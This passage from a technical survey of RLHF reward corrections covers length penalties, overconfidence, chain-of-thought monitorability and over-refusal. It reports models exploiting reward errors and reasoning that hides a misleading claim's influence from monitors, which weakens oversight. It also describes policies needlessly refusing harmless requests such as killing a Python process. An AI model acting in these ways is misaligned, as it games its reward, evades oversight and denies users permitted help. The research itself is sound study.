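Deleting a term changes the gaps between scores as well as which responses score highest. Doubling every score acts like halving β, so a correction that narrows the gaps acts partly like a stronger KL penalty, and one that widens them partly like a weaker penalty.

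The size of a reward can be measured by its average squared score over the reference model's responses. For the original reward in the worked example, this is

a² + b² + w² + 2ρab + 2saw = 3 − 1 + 0.6 = 2.6

After the correction it is b² + w² = 2. The typical score is about 12% smaller, so the corrected reward at β = 4 produces the policy it would produce at β = 4.56 if its scores were scaled back up to their original size.

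To separate the two effects, Lamparth and colleagues suggest multiplying the corrected reward by a constant that restores its original size, here 1.14. This raises mean quality from 0.25 to 0.285. So of the total loss of 0.075, about 0.035 comes from the smaller scale and 0.040 from the change in what the reward favours. But restoring the scale also raises mean confidence to 0.285.

A correction can also make the scores larger. Lamparth and colleagues give an example with a = 0.5, b = w = 1, ρ = −0.6 and s = −0.4. The length term partly cancels the other two, and deleting it raises the average squared score from 1.25 to 2. This has the same effect as lowering β by about a fifth. Developers might then blame the new reward for behaviour that comes from optimising it harder.

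Comparing rewards at the same β can also mislead because some rewards move the policy further from the reference model than others. In the worked example, a perfect reward containing only the quality term would give a mean quality of 0.25 at β = 4, the same as the corrected reward. The original, biased reward gives 0.325 because it moves the policy further. At the same KL divergence, a perfect reward would reach about 0.40 in the original reward's case and 0.35 in the corrected reward's. The original reward therefore achieves about 81% of the possible gain in quality and the corrected reward about 71%. The correction did make the reward a worse guide to quality, but by less than the drop from 0.325 to 0.25 suggests.

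Even when the scale has been fixed on an audit set, many training programs divide the scores by their current standard deviation at each step, so the effective β shifts again as the policy changes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores both on the audit set and during training.

### Changes that leave the policy alone

With one response per prompt, the guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only additions that are the same for every response. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy shows why no other addition is harmless at a given β:

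reward(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

If two rewards produce the same policy, the first term on the right is the same for both, so the rewards can differ only in the last term, which depends on the prompt x but not on the response y. A length correction changes the rewards of long and short responses to the same prompt by different amounts, so it always changes the policy.

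Shifts that depend only on the prompt can still spoil a correction indirectly. Suppose that one prompt needs a short answer, and that responses of 100 and 120 tokens both score 2. Another needs a long answer, and responses of 300 and 320 tokens both score 6. Length does not affect the score within either prompt. But a line fitted to all four responses rises by about 2 points per 100 tokens, so the developers would conclude that the reward is biased towards length. After they subtract this trend, the 120-token response scores 0.4 points less than the 100-token one, which introduces an incentive to shorten answers during training.

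Lamparth and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the lengths. In the example, all the scores become zero, and so does the estimated length bias. They recommend estimating the bias with and without this subtraction. If the bias is large across prompts but small within them, it mostly reflects which prompts need long answers. The policy can't exploit such a bias because it doesn't choose its prompts.

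### How far the model supports the idea of substitution

The Gaussian model only partly supports Lamparth and colleagues' description of bias substitution as optimisation pressure moving from one trait to another. The change in confidence, −ρa ÷ β, does not depend on b, the reward for confidence. If b were zero in the worked example, the correction would still raise mean confidence by the same amount, from −0.125 to 0, the reference model's average. But the corrected reward would put no pressure on confidence.

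The classification also counts a shift in either direction. If ρ is +0.5 instead of −0.5, deleting the length term lowers mean confidence from 0.375 to 0.25. Confidence, which the reward had inflated, moves back towards normal, but the correction still counts as bias substitution because quality falls. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated example of harmful substitution is of this kind, with the second spurious feature falling by 0.156. Anyone using these categories therefore needs to know the direction of the shift as well as its size.

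The rise in confidence also does not cause the loss of quality in the worked example. The loss is saw ÷ β, which depends on the correlation between length and quality, not on ρ. If ρ were 0, confidence would not change, but quality would still fall by 0.075. The outcome would then count as overcorrection, even though the harm and its cause would be the same.

This follows from the definition of a spurious feature. If confidence adds nothing to the true reward, a rise in confidence can't directly reduce that reward. But most people would say that overconfidence matters, because it misleads users about which answers to trust. Suppose the true reward subtracts 0.5 for every unit of confidence. The correction then lowers the true return by 0.075 through quality and by another 0.0625 through confidence. Confidence is no longer spurious, however, so the classification no longer includes it in the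 check for side shifts. This case would therefore count as overcorrection, even though it fits the term "substitution" best.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that dividing traits into spurious and relevant ones is crude, since a trait such as length can be partly informative and partly misleading. They regard their classification as cautious because it leaves out shifts in partly informative traits. They also point out that it compares only averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and too hesitant on easy ones while its mean confidence stayed the same.

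The straight-line version of the model also leaves out overoptimisation. In the worked example, mean quality is 1.3 ÷ β under the original reward and 1 ÷ β under the corrected one, so weakening the KL penalty always raises the true return. The loss therefore doesn't come from overoptimisation.

### Selection during training

The Gaussian model compares two finished policies and leaves out how training gets from one to the other. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines that process. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can act on the cause.

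In the Gaussian model, such a pressure on a trait can be measured by the trait's covariance with the reward. As the KL penalty weakens and 1 ÷ β rises from zero, the trait's average changes at a rate equal to this covariance. In the worked example, the rate for confidence is 0.5 under the original reward and 1 under the corrected one. The same rule holds for optimal policies that are not Gaussian, but the covariance must be remeasured as the policy changes, so a trait with a high covariance at the start may gain little later, or the reverse.

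This matters because real training stops before it reaches the optimum, and two traits with the same final average may reach it at different speeds. Apollo Research studies how often traits appear during a training run, while Lamparth and colleagues study how an edit to the reward changes the result at the end of one. Measuring both would show whether a side shift appeared as soon as the correction took effect or built up later.

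A bell curve that only moves its centre also can't represent a rare strategy taking over. *Physics of RL* uses a different toy model to ask when training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get a high reward, over behaviour that scores well without it. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be, and the minimum diversity plotted against the initial frequency is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

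## A length penalty that made a language model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length penalty on a real language model and measured its effect on accuracy and confidence as well as length. By then, researchers had spent several years measuring the bias towards long answers and trying to remove it.

### Why learned rewards favour long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, using three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and computer-generated comparisons of dialogue. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones, and from 59 to 94 in the dialogues.

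Reward scores rose as well. To measure how much of the rise was unrelated to length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained for the general questions, 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions. They then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. On the general questions, AI judges standing in for human raters preferred this policy's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward.

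The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of the pairs for the general questions, 60% for the technical ones and 63% for the dialogues. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was between 0.55 and 0.72. Length is easier to learn than much of what makes an answer good. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models could barely distinguish between the two answers in most pairs. When a reward model was confident, it had usually picked the longer answer, whether or not people had preferred it.

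This also makes the bias hard to remove from the data. Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy on the general questions then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On the dialogues, the correlation with length hardly changed.

They also tried a penalty during training:

new score = old score + (1 − length ÷ N) × spread

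Here N is a length the answers should not exceed, and the spread is a running average of the standard deviation of the scores. On two of the three datasets, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward. On the dialogues, the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the penalised policy's answers to the unpenalised policy's only 44% of the time.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) moves the correction into the reward model. This model has two output layers, or heads, and is trained so that the sum of their outputs predicts people's choices. An extra training term pushes one head's output to correlate with length and the other's not to. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other one. Chen and colleagues compared this method with a fixed penalty per token, the kind that Lamparth and colleagues later used. The penalty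 improved the trade-off between length and the judges' ratings, but the two-headed model improved it more.

A fixed penalty per token also suits only a linear bias, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a nonlinear one in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. In their reward models, scores rose steeply with length among short responses, rose more slowly among medium ones, and varied erratically among long ones. Their data also show why ordinary accuracy figures hide the bias. A standard reward model picked the preferred response 80% of the time when that response was the longer of the two, but only 59% when it was the shorter. Because longer responses were preferred in 58% of the test pairs, a reward model that favours length gains more on those pairs than it loses on the rest.

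Researchers evaluated these corrections mainly by length and by the preferences of human or AI judges. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published papers on correcting reward biases and found none that measured the trained policy's confidence.

### The experiment

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of user requests, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02. The model generated four responses per prompt, each up to 256 tokens long, and a fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored them.

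The length penalty was λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. λ = 8 is a strong penalty because it lets a response beat another that is 50 tokens longer and scores almost 4 points higher before the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 4-point lead means people would prefer the longer response about 98% of the time.

The researchers then tested the trained policies on tasks outside the training data. They used 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which the policy answered with a single letter each. They also used 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which has no answer options. For each of these, the policy gave its best answer and a probability that the answer was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the answer matched the known one.

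The stated probabilities give three measures:

- Mean stated confidence is the average probability the policy gave.
- Expected calibration error shows how far those probabilities are from the truth. The researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. If a policy states 80% for every answer and gets 56% right, its error is 0.24.
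- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) shows whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and confidence that carries no information gives 0.5.

The results below are averages over the four runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

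| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
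| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

The penalty shortened responses, but at λ = 8 the policy's accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 15 percentage points, while its stated confidence rose slightly. Anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and judged the penalty a success. All four changes in the lower rows of the table are statistically significant at λ = 8. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model on all of these measures, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

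At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Lamparth and colleagues regard this setting as a halfway point where four runs were too few to detect the effect. The policy's answers were about as long as the original model's at λ = 4 and much shorter at λ = 8. Training without the penalty had lengthened them by only 12 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token limit. Clear harm therefore appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than the original model's.

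The interval for TriviaQA at λ = 8 spans 23 percentage points. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error alone would give an interval of about three points for the average of four runs, so the runs must have differed greatly from one another. A developer who trained once with this penalty might have seen much less damage than the average, or much more.

### From shorter answers to overconfidence

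Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy shortened its answers by dropping hedges such as "I'm not certain". Earlier research found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers and lower scores to correct answers that hedge. The length penalty therefore removes phrases that already lowered the score.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Lamparth and colleagues did not count hedges before and after training, or check whether this reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers of the same length. They expect the second check would support their explanation. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would also help test it. If confidence rose just as much, any bias toward confidence in the reward model would not be needed to explain the result.

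The confidence test also measures a different behaviour from the one the penalty acts on. Training shortened open-ended answers, but the test asked for a number, and "0.84" is no longer than "0.80". The explanation therefore depends on a further assumption, that a model that learns to drop hedges will also state higher probabilities. This can happen, because training on one kind of response often changes others.

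The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often and did not lower its stated confidence to match. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Of that 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence, so lost hedges do not explain most of it.

It is less clear why the policy was wrong more often, since dropping "I'm not certain" does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The shorter answers may have lost steps that helped the policy recall facts, although trivia answers need few such steps. MMLU accuracy held steady, which suggests that the policy had not forgotten facts in general, but MMLU is multiple choice, and recognising the right option is easier than producing an answer.

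Another possible explanation is that the policy refused more questions, which the grader would count as wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider this unlikely, partly because the fall in AUROC shows that confidence became less informative, which a uniform shift in the stated probabilities could not cause. But that argument is about how the policy reports its confidence and doesn't show whether it refused more often. Counting the refusals in the existing answers would settle the question.

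The reward model had other flaws that training could have exploited. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote responses without changing their length. They tested 17 attributes and found 10 that raised the reward model's score but that a stronger language model rated unfavourably. These included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit did not test confidence, and a flaw in a reward model does not always show up in the policy.

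### Substitution or overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution. Overcorrection seems like a reasonable alternative label, since the strong penalty made answers much shorter than they originally were and accuracy fell.

They reply that stated confidence also rose, which rules out overcorrection as they define it. They add that MMLU scores stayed stable, so the model lost accuracy on open-ended questions specifically rather than ability in general. They treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as spurious with respect to it.

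The reply is correct under their definitions. But as in the Gaussian model, the label does not mean that the shift in confidence caused the loss. A rise of four percentage points in stated confidence cannot by itself make 15% of the answers wrong.

The runs at λ = 4 amount to the partial correction that Lamparth and colleagues recommend as a test for an excessive penalty. Accuracy in these runs was 0.52, compared with 0.56 without a penalty, so nothing suggests that a milder penalty would have made the answers more accurate. But developers who add a length penalty usually value brevity for its own sake. Some might accept answers 8% shorter in exchange for a small and uncertain loss of accuracy, though none would want the result at λ = 8.

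The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single AI judge graded all the trivia answers. It shows that a length penalty can make a model overconfident in an ordinary training setup, but not how often this happens or whether the effect would be as large in larger models. The researchers also tested whether the policies abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them, a form of flattery, and found no significant change.

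### Refusals after a length penalty

A length penalty had a different side effect in an earlier experiment. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used Singhal and colleagues' penalty formula as one of several baselines for their own method. They set N to 250 tokens for dialogue and 100 for summaries, so 100 extra tokens in dialogue lowered the reward by 0.4 standard deviations.

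Lamparth and colleagues describe three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained with this penalty. Late in training, GPT-4 chose these models' answers less and less often, even though the penalty kept their length down. Miao and colleagues identified the remaining problem as the policy refusing requests it could safely have answered.

A refusal is one of the shortest replies a chatbot can give, so a length penalty could easily encourage it. But Miao and colleagues gave examples of refusals without comparing how often policies refused with and without the penalty. The same reward model might have led to refusals even without it. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that controlling length does not stop a policy from exploiting other errors in the reward.

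### Penalising only correct answers

Length penalties have become common in training reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. These chains can run to thousands of tokens, and each token takes time and money to generate. Reasoning models often train on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. This allows a safeguard that was unavailable for the open-ended prompts in UltraFeedback.

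Without the safeguard, a length penalty can ruin training. *OrderGrad* (2026) reports a GRPO run that gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.2 points for length. A correct answer always scored higher than a wrong one, yet the policy performed poorly and collapsed into very short responses.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain such a collapse. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem are all wrong, with lengths of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. With that run's maximum length of 3,072 tokens, their rewards range only from −0.03 to −0.13. But after GRPO rescales them, the shortest attempt scores +1.34. In a group of four equally long attempts, two right and two wrong, each correct attempt would score +1. So on problems that the policy cannot yet solve, training rewards it for ending its attempts early at least as strongly as it rewards correct answers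 elsewhere.

Applying the penalty only to correct answers prevents this. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form:

score = 1 − k × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

As long as k × length stays below 1, every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one. All wrong answers score 0, so if every attempt at a problem fails, the lengths of those attempts make no difference. The policy therefore learns to be brief only on problems it can solve, and can still produce long reasoning on the rest.

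*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents Short-RL, a method that penalises length only in correct answers and switches the penalty off if accuracy drops across a batch of problems, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Switching the penalty off helps because a penalty with a fixed weight would continue unchanged even as accuracy fell. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that, in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave shorter outputs and higher accuracy than rewarding it in all answers.

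The safeguard fails if the penalty is too strong. *ExpThink* (2026) varied the reward for correct but wordy answers. When that reward was 0, these answers earned no more than wrong ones. The policy learned to write very short answers, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell to 8%. Raising the reward to 0.3 restored only part of the accuracy.

Because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, a length penalty can also make some correct answers less likely. In *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 language model, a correct answer earned 1 point if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers earned nothing. Suppose a group of eight contains three short correct answers, three long correct ones and two wrong ones. The average reward is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.56, so the long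 correct answers score below average and training makes them less likely.

If half of the correct answers count as short, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct. The average reward is 0.75p, where p is the share of correct answers, and it exceeds 0.5 once p is greater than 2/3. The reward therefore discourages careful long derivations on problems the policy has nearly mastered. *Think Twice* reports that training cut the median answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 1,122 tokens while accuracy rose from 36% to 44%. But the reward discouraged every correct derivation longer than the length budget of 1,240 tokens.

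*Learning When to Stop* (2025) penalised length only in correct answers and centred the penalty so that it averaged zero over them. It found that the policy could still become less accurate as it became briefer. Under this scheme, a group's total reward rises only when more of its answers are correct, but a shorter correct answer still earns more than a longer one, so training reinforces brevity.

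Chatbots trained on learned rewards pose a further difficulty because their answers aren't labelled as correct or incorrect. One could instead penalise length only in answers that the reward model scores above some threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested several such thresholds, and the resulting policies wrote overly short answers and performed worse than the paper's own method, which multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length. This makes the length penalty change smoothly with the score instead of switching on at a threshold. Nobody has repeated the trivia experiment of Lamparth and colleagues with this kind of correction.

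### Whether shorter reasoning still explains the answer

People and monitoring programs read a model's chain of thought to learn why it gave an answer. As well as lowering accuracy, a length penalty could remove the parts of the chain that reveal the reason. The 2026 evidence on whether it removes them is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things.

One test of faithful reasoning adds a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion, and examines cases where the hint changes the model's answer. The reasoning counts as faithful if it presents the hint as a reason for the choice. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, were trained with a length penalty on correct mathematics answers only, and their faithfulness on this test rose as their chains of reasoning became shorter. Comparing chains of equal length explained less than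 half of the rise in Qwen3-4B, and the rest is unexplained. The result also depends on the definition of faithfulness. In an earlier set of penalised models, faithfulness rose under this definition but fell if any mention of the hint counted.

The same penalty made Qwen3-4B take more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling errors in a long text that had exactly one, the original model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked only paragraph by paragraph. When rewriting code, it often left out parts that didn't need changing, but included them when they did. Both penalised models, and a third with a similar penalty, also refused requests involving fraud curtly more often and with an explanation less often, though their overall refusal rates changed only slightly.

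In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They compared three ways of shortening the reasoning: cutting it off at a fixed limit, putting a target length in the prompt, and rewarding correct answers for being shorter than others in their group. All the training used competition mathematics.

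Faithfulness here means how well the reasoning helps someone predict the model's other answers. A second language model saw one case, such as a patient's medical record, along with the first model's answer, and had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case. It did this with and without seeing the reasoning. The faithfulness score is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the reasoning closes, so reasoning that raises the rate of correct predictions from 60% to 72% scores 30%.

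This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, prompting for a target length shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the score from 38% to about 21%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the drop usually came mainly from the models becoming less consistent, rather than from information missing in the reasoning. The models gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and no explanation can predict an answer that varies at random. Changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only at 0.46 with changes in length.

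On a diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with a medium target length, it answered "yes" for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose and about half of those with levels between normal and diabetic. It still described raised glucose as the main risk. Its explanations had hardly changed even though its answers had become less reliable, as with the Llama policy's stated confidence.

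The length penalty did not always reduce faithfulness. In Qwen3-8B, rewarding answers for being shorter than others in their group shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised the faithfulness score from 30% to 33%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a test closer to the hint experiments, checking whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell when something in the prompt has changed the answer. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1, counting both missed influences and false alarms. When the influence was the user's own opinions, training lowered the score by at most 0.08 for any model. When it was a misleading claim in a medical question, the score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for every model trained to the shortest target length. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the misleading claim, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the claim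 in 40%, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the claim but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds, so the reasoning gave no sign that the claim had influenced the answer.

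## Penalties for harmful answers and needless refusals

A length penalty can encourage refusals because they are short, but a penalty for harmful answers encourages them far more directly. A reply that contains no information can hardly do harm, so a policy can avoid the penalty by refusing every prompt, without learning which answers are dangerous. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, a term that excludes declining to answer because of uncertainty.

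Programmers ask "How can I kill a Python process?" when they want to stop a running program. Suppose a correct answer gets 3 points for helpfulness, a refusal gets 0, and the developers subtract 4 points for each unit of harm. If the harm score is accurate, it is 0 for both replies, and the answer scores 3 points higher than the refusal. If the word "kill" raises the answer's harm score to 1, the answer's total falls to −1 and the refusal scores higher. With β = 1, the ideal policy's odds of answering rather than refusing are about 20 times the reference model's in the first case and about 0.4 times in the second.

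Even an accurate harm score can lead to needless refusals if the policy cannot tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose it treats all requests containing "kill" alike, gains 3 points for answering a harmless one and loses 30 for answering a dangerous one. Refusing them all then scores better once more than one in eleven is dangerous. The dangerous share is easily higher than that among training prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, so the developers have to add enough similar-sounding harmless prompts to lower it.

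### Evasive answers at Anthropic

Anthropic ran into this problem in its early work on RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The second set therefore recorded what the model should not do, but contained little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

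A policy could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by replying "I can't answer that". Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with those in the comparison data and found that its harmlessness was near the top of the range but its helpfulness was ordinary. They concluded that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

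Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Anthropic's researchers also proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead of the worst, so that the model could learn to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. One goal of Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), was an assistant that was harmless but not evasive. The paper attributed the earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, that assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

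### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

Changing the mix of prompts balances helpfulness and harmlessness only indirectly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead had annotators rank answers separately for each. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

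The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model gives harmful answers positive numbers and harmless ones negative numbers. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier λ as the penalty weight. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models give each answer a reward R and a cost C.
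2. The training program updates a running average of the cost and subtracts the limit from it.
3. It adjusts the multiplier by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit), where α sets the size of the step.
4. It updates the policy to increase (R − λ × C) ÷ (1 + λ), while also applying a KL penalty.

The first round started with λ = 1, α = 0.01 and a cost limit of 0. With an average cost of 2, the first update raises ln λ by 0.02, which takes λ to about 1.02, and λ would double after about 25 updates if the cost stayed at 2. λ falls once the average cost is below the limit. Updating ln λ keeps λ positive, and dividing by 1 + λ stops the policy updates from growing with λ. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has two thirds of the weight at λ = 2.

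Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and collected new data each time. Harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. They also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the best weights, 1 and 2, gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. At an exact optimum, some fixed weight would give the same result as the multiplier, so the advantage must come from the path that training took or from a good weight between the ones they tried.

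The constraint sets the weight but does not correct errors in the cost model. In the third round, the cost model correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. If it assigns a positive cost to instructions for killing a Python process, those instructions count towards the limit just as dangerous ones do. Refusing the question then helps the policy satisfy the constraint.

An answer can also lose to a refusal when the cost model correctly classifies both as safe. Suppose the answer has a cost of −1 and the refusal has a cost of −5. With λ = 1, refusing gains 4 points, so the policy answers only if the answer scores more than 4 points higher on helpfulness. This happens because the limit applies to the average cost, and the penalty still favours lower costs among responses that are already safe.

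Limiting the average cost also permits occasional bad answers. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. In the second and third rounds they lowered the limit to −3, which left more room for error but also increased the pressure to refuse. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor that replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. This protects better against unlucky averages, but the guarantee still applies to the cost model's scores, not harm itself.

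### Rule-based rewards

A safety reward can go badly wrong without affecting the safety score. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a policy on human comparisons that included safety data. The policy refused every harmless prompt in their test set and achieved a "perfect" safety score.

The cause was a gap in the comparisons. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example, and the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, it gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of all comparisons, but it ruined the policy. The researchers repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal, and trained a new model as a baseline.

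Their own method scores refusals directly. A language model acts as a grader and estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "criticises the user". The total reward is

total = helpfulness reward + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of them, and each w is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights on computer-generated responses, so that the total ranks them as the written policy requires. For the Python question, the policy requires an answer, so a refusal loses points whenever the model produces one in training.

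Mu and colleagues reported both kinds of error. The table gives them as failure rates for their largest models.

| Training | Harmful answers (human graders) | Needless refusals (human graders) | Harmful answers (automatic test) | Needless refusals (automatic test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| With human safety comparisons | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
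| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

Mu and colleagues combined the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals into one score that treats them as equally important, and the rule-based model scored best. But developers may consider harmful answers much worse than needless refusals. On the human graders' figures, the model trained on human comparisons is better if one percentage point of harmful answers matters more than about 4.5 points of needless refusals. On the automatic figures, the threshold is about 2 points.

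They also varied the size of the grader. The smallest was right about the statements 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. This supports the view that errors in the harm score cause needless refusals, and that a more accurate score can reduce those refusals without making the policy less safe.

### Measuring both errors

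*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the standard small test for over-refusal, predates rule-based rewards. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Some use a word with two meanings, some use a figure of speech, and others ask about video games or historical events. For comparison, the researchers made small edits to produce 200 unsafe prompts, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

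They read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model refuses but also answers. The results below are for the safe prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
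| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the models are too sensitive to particular words. Llama 2, for example, would not say where to buy a can of coke because it took the question to be about drugs. The unsafe prompts are needed to identify models such as Mistral 7B, which refused almost none of the safe prompts but also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

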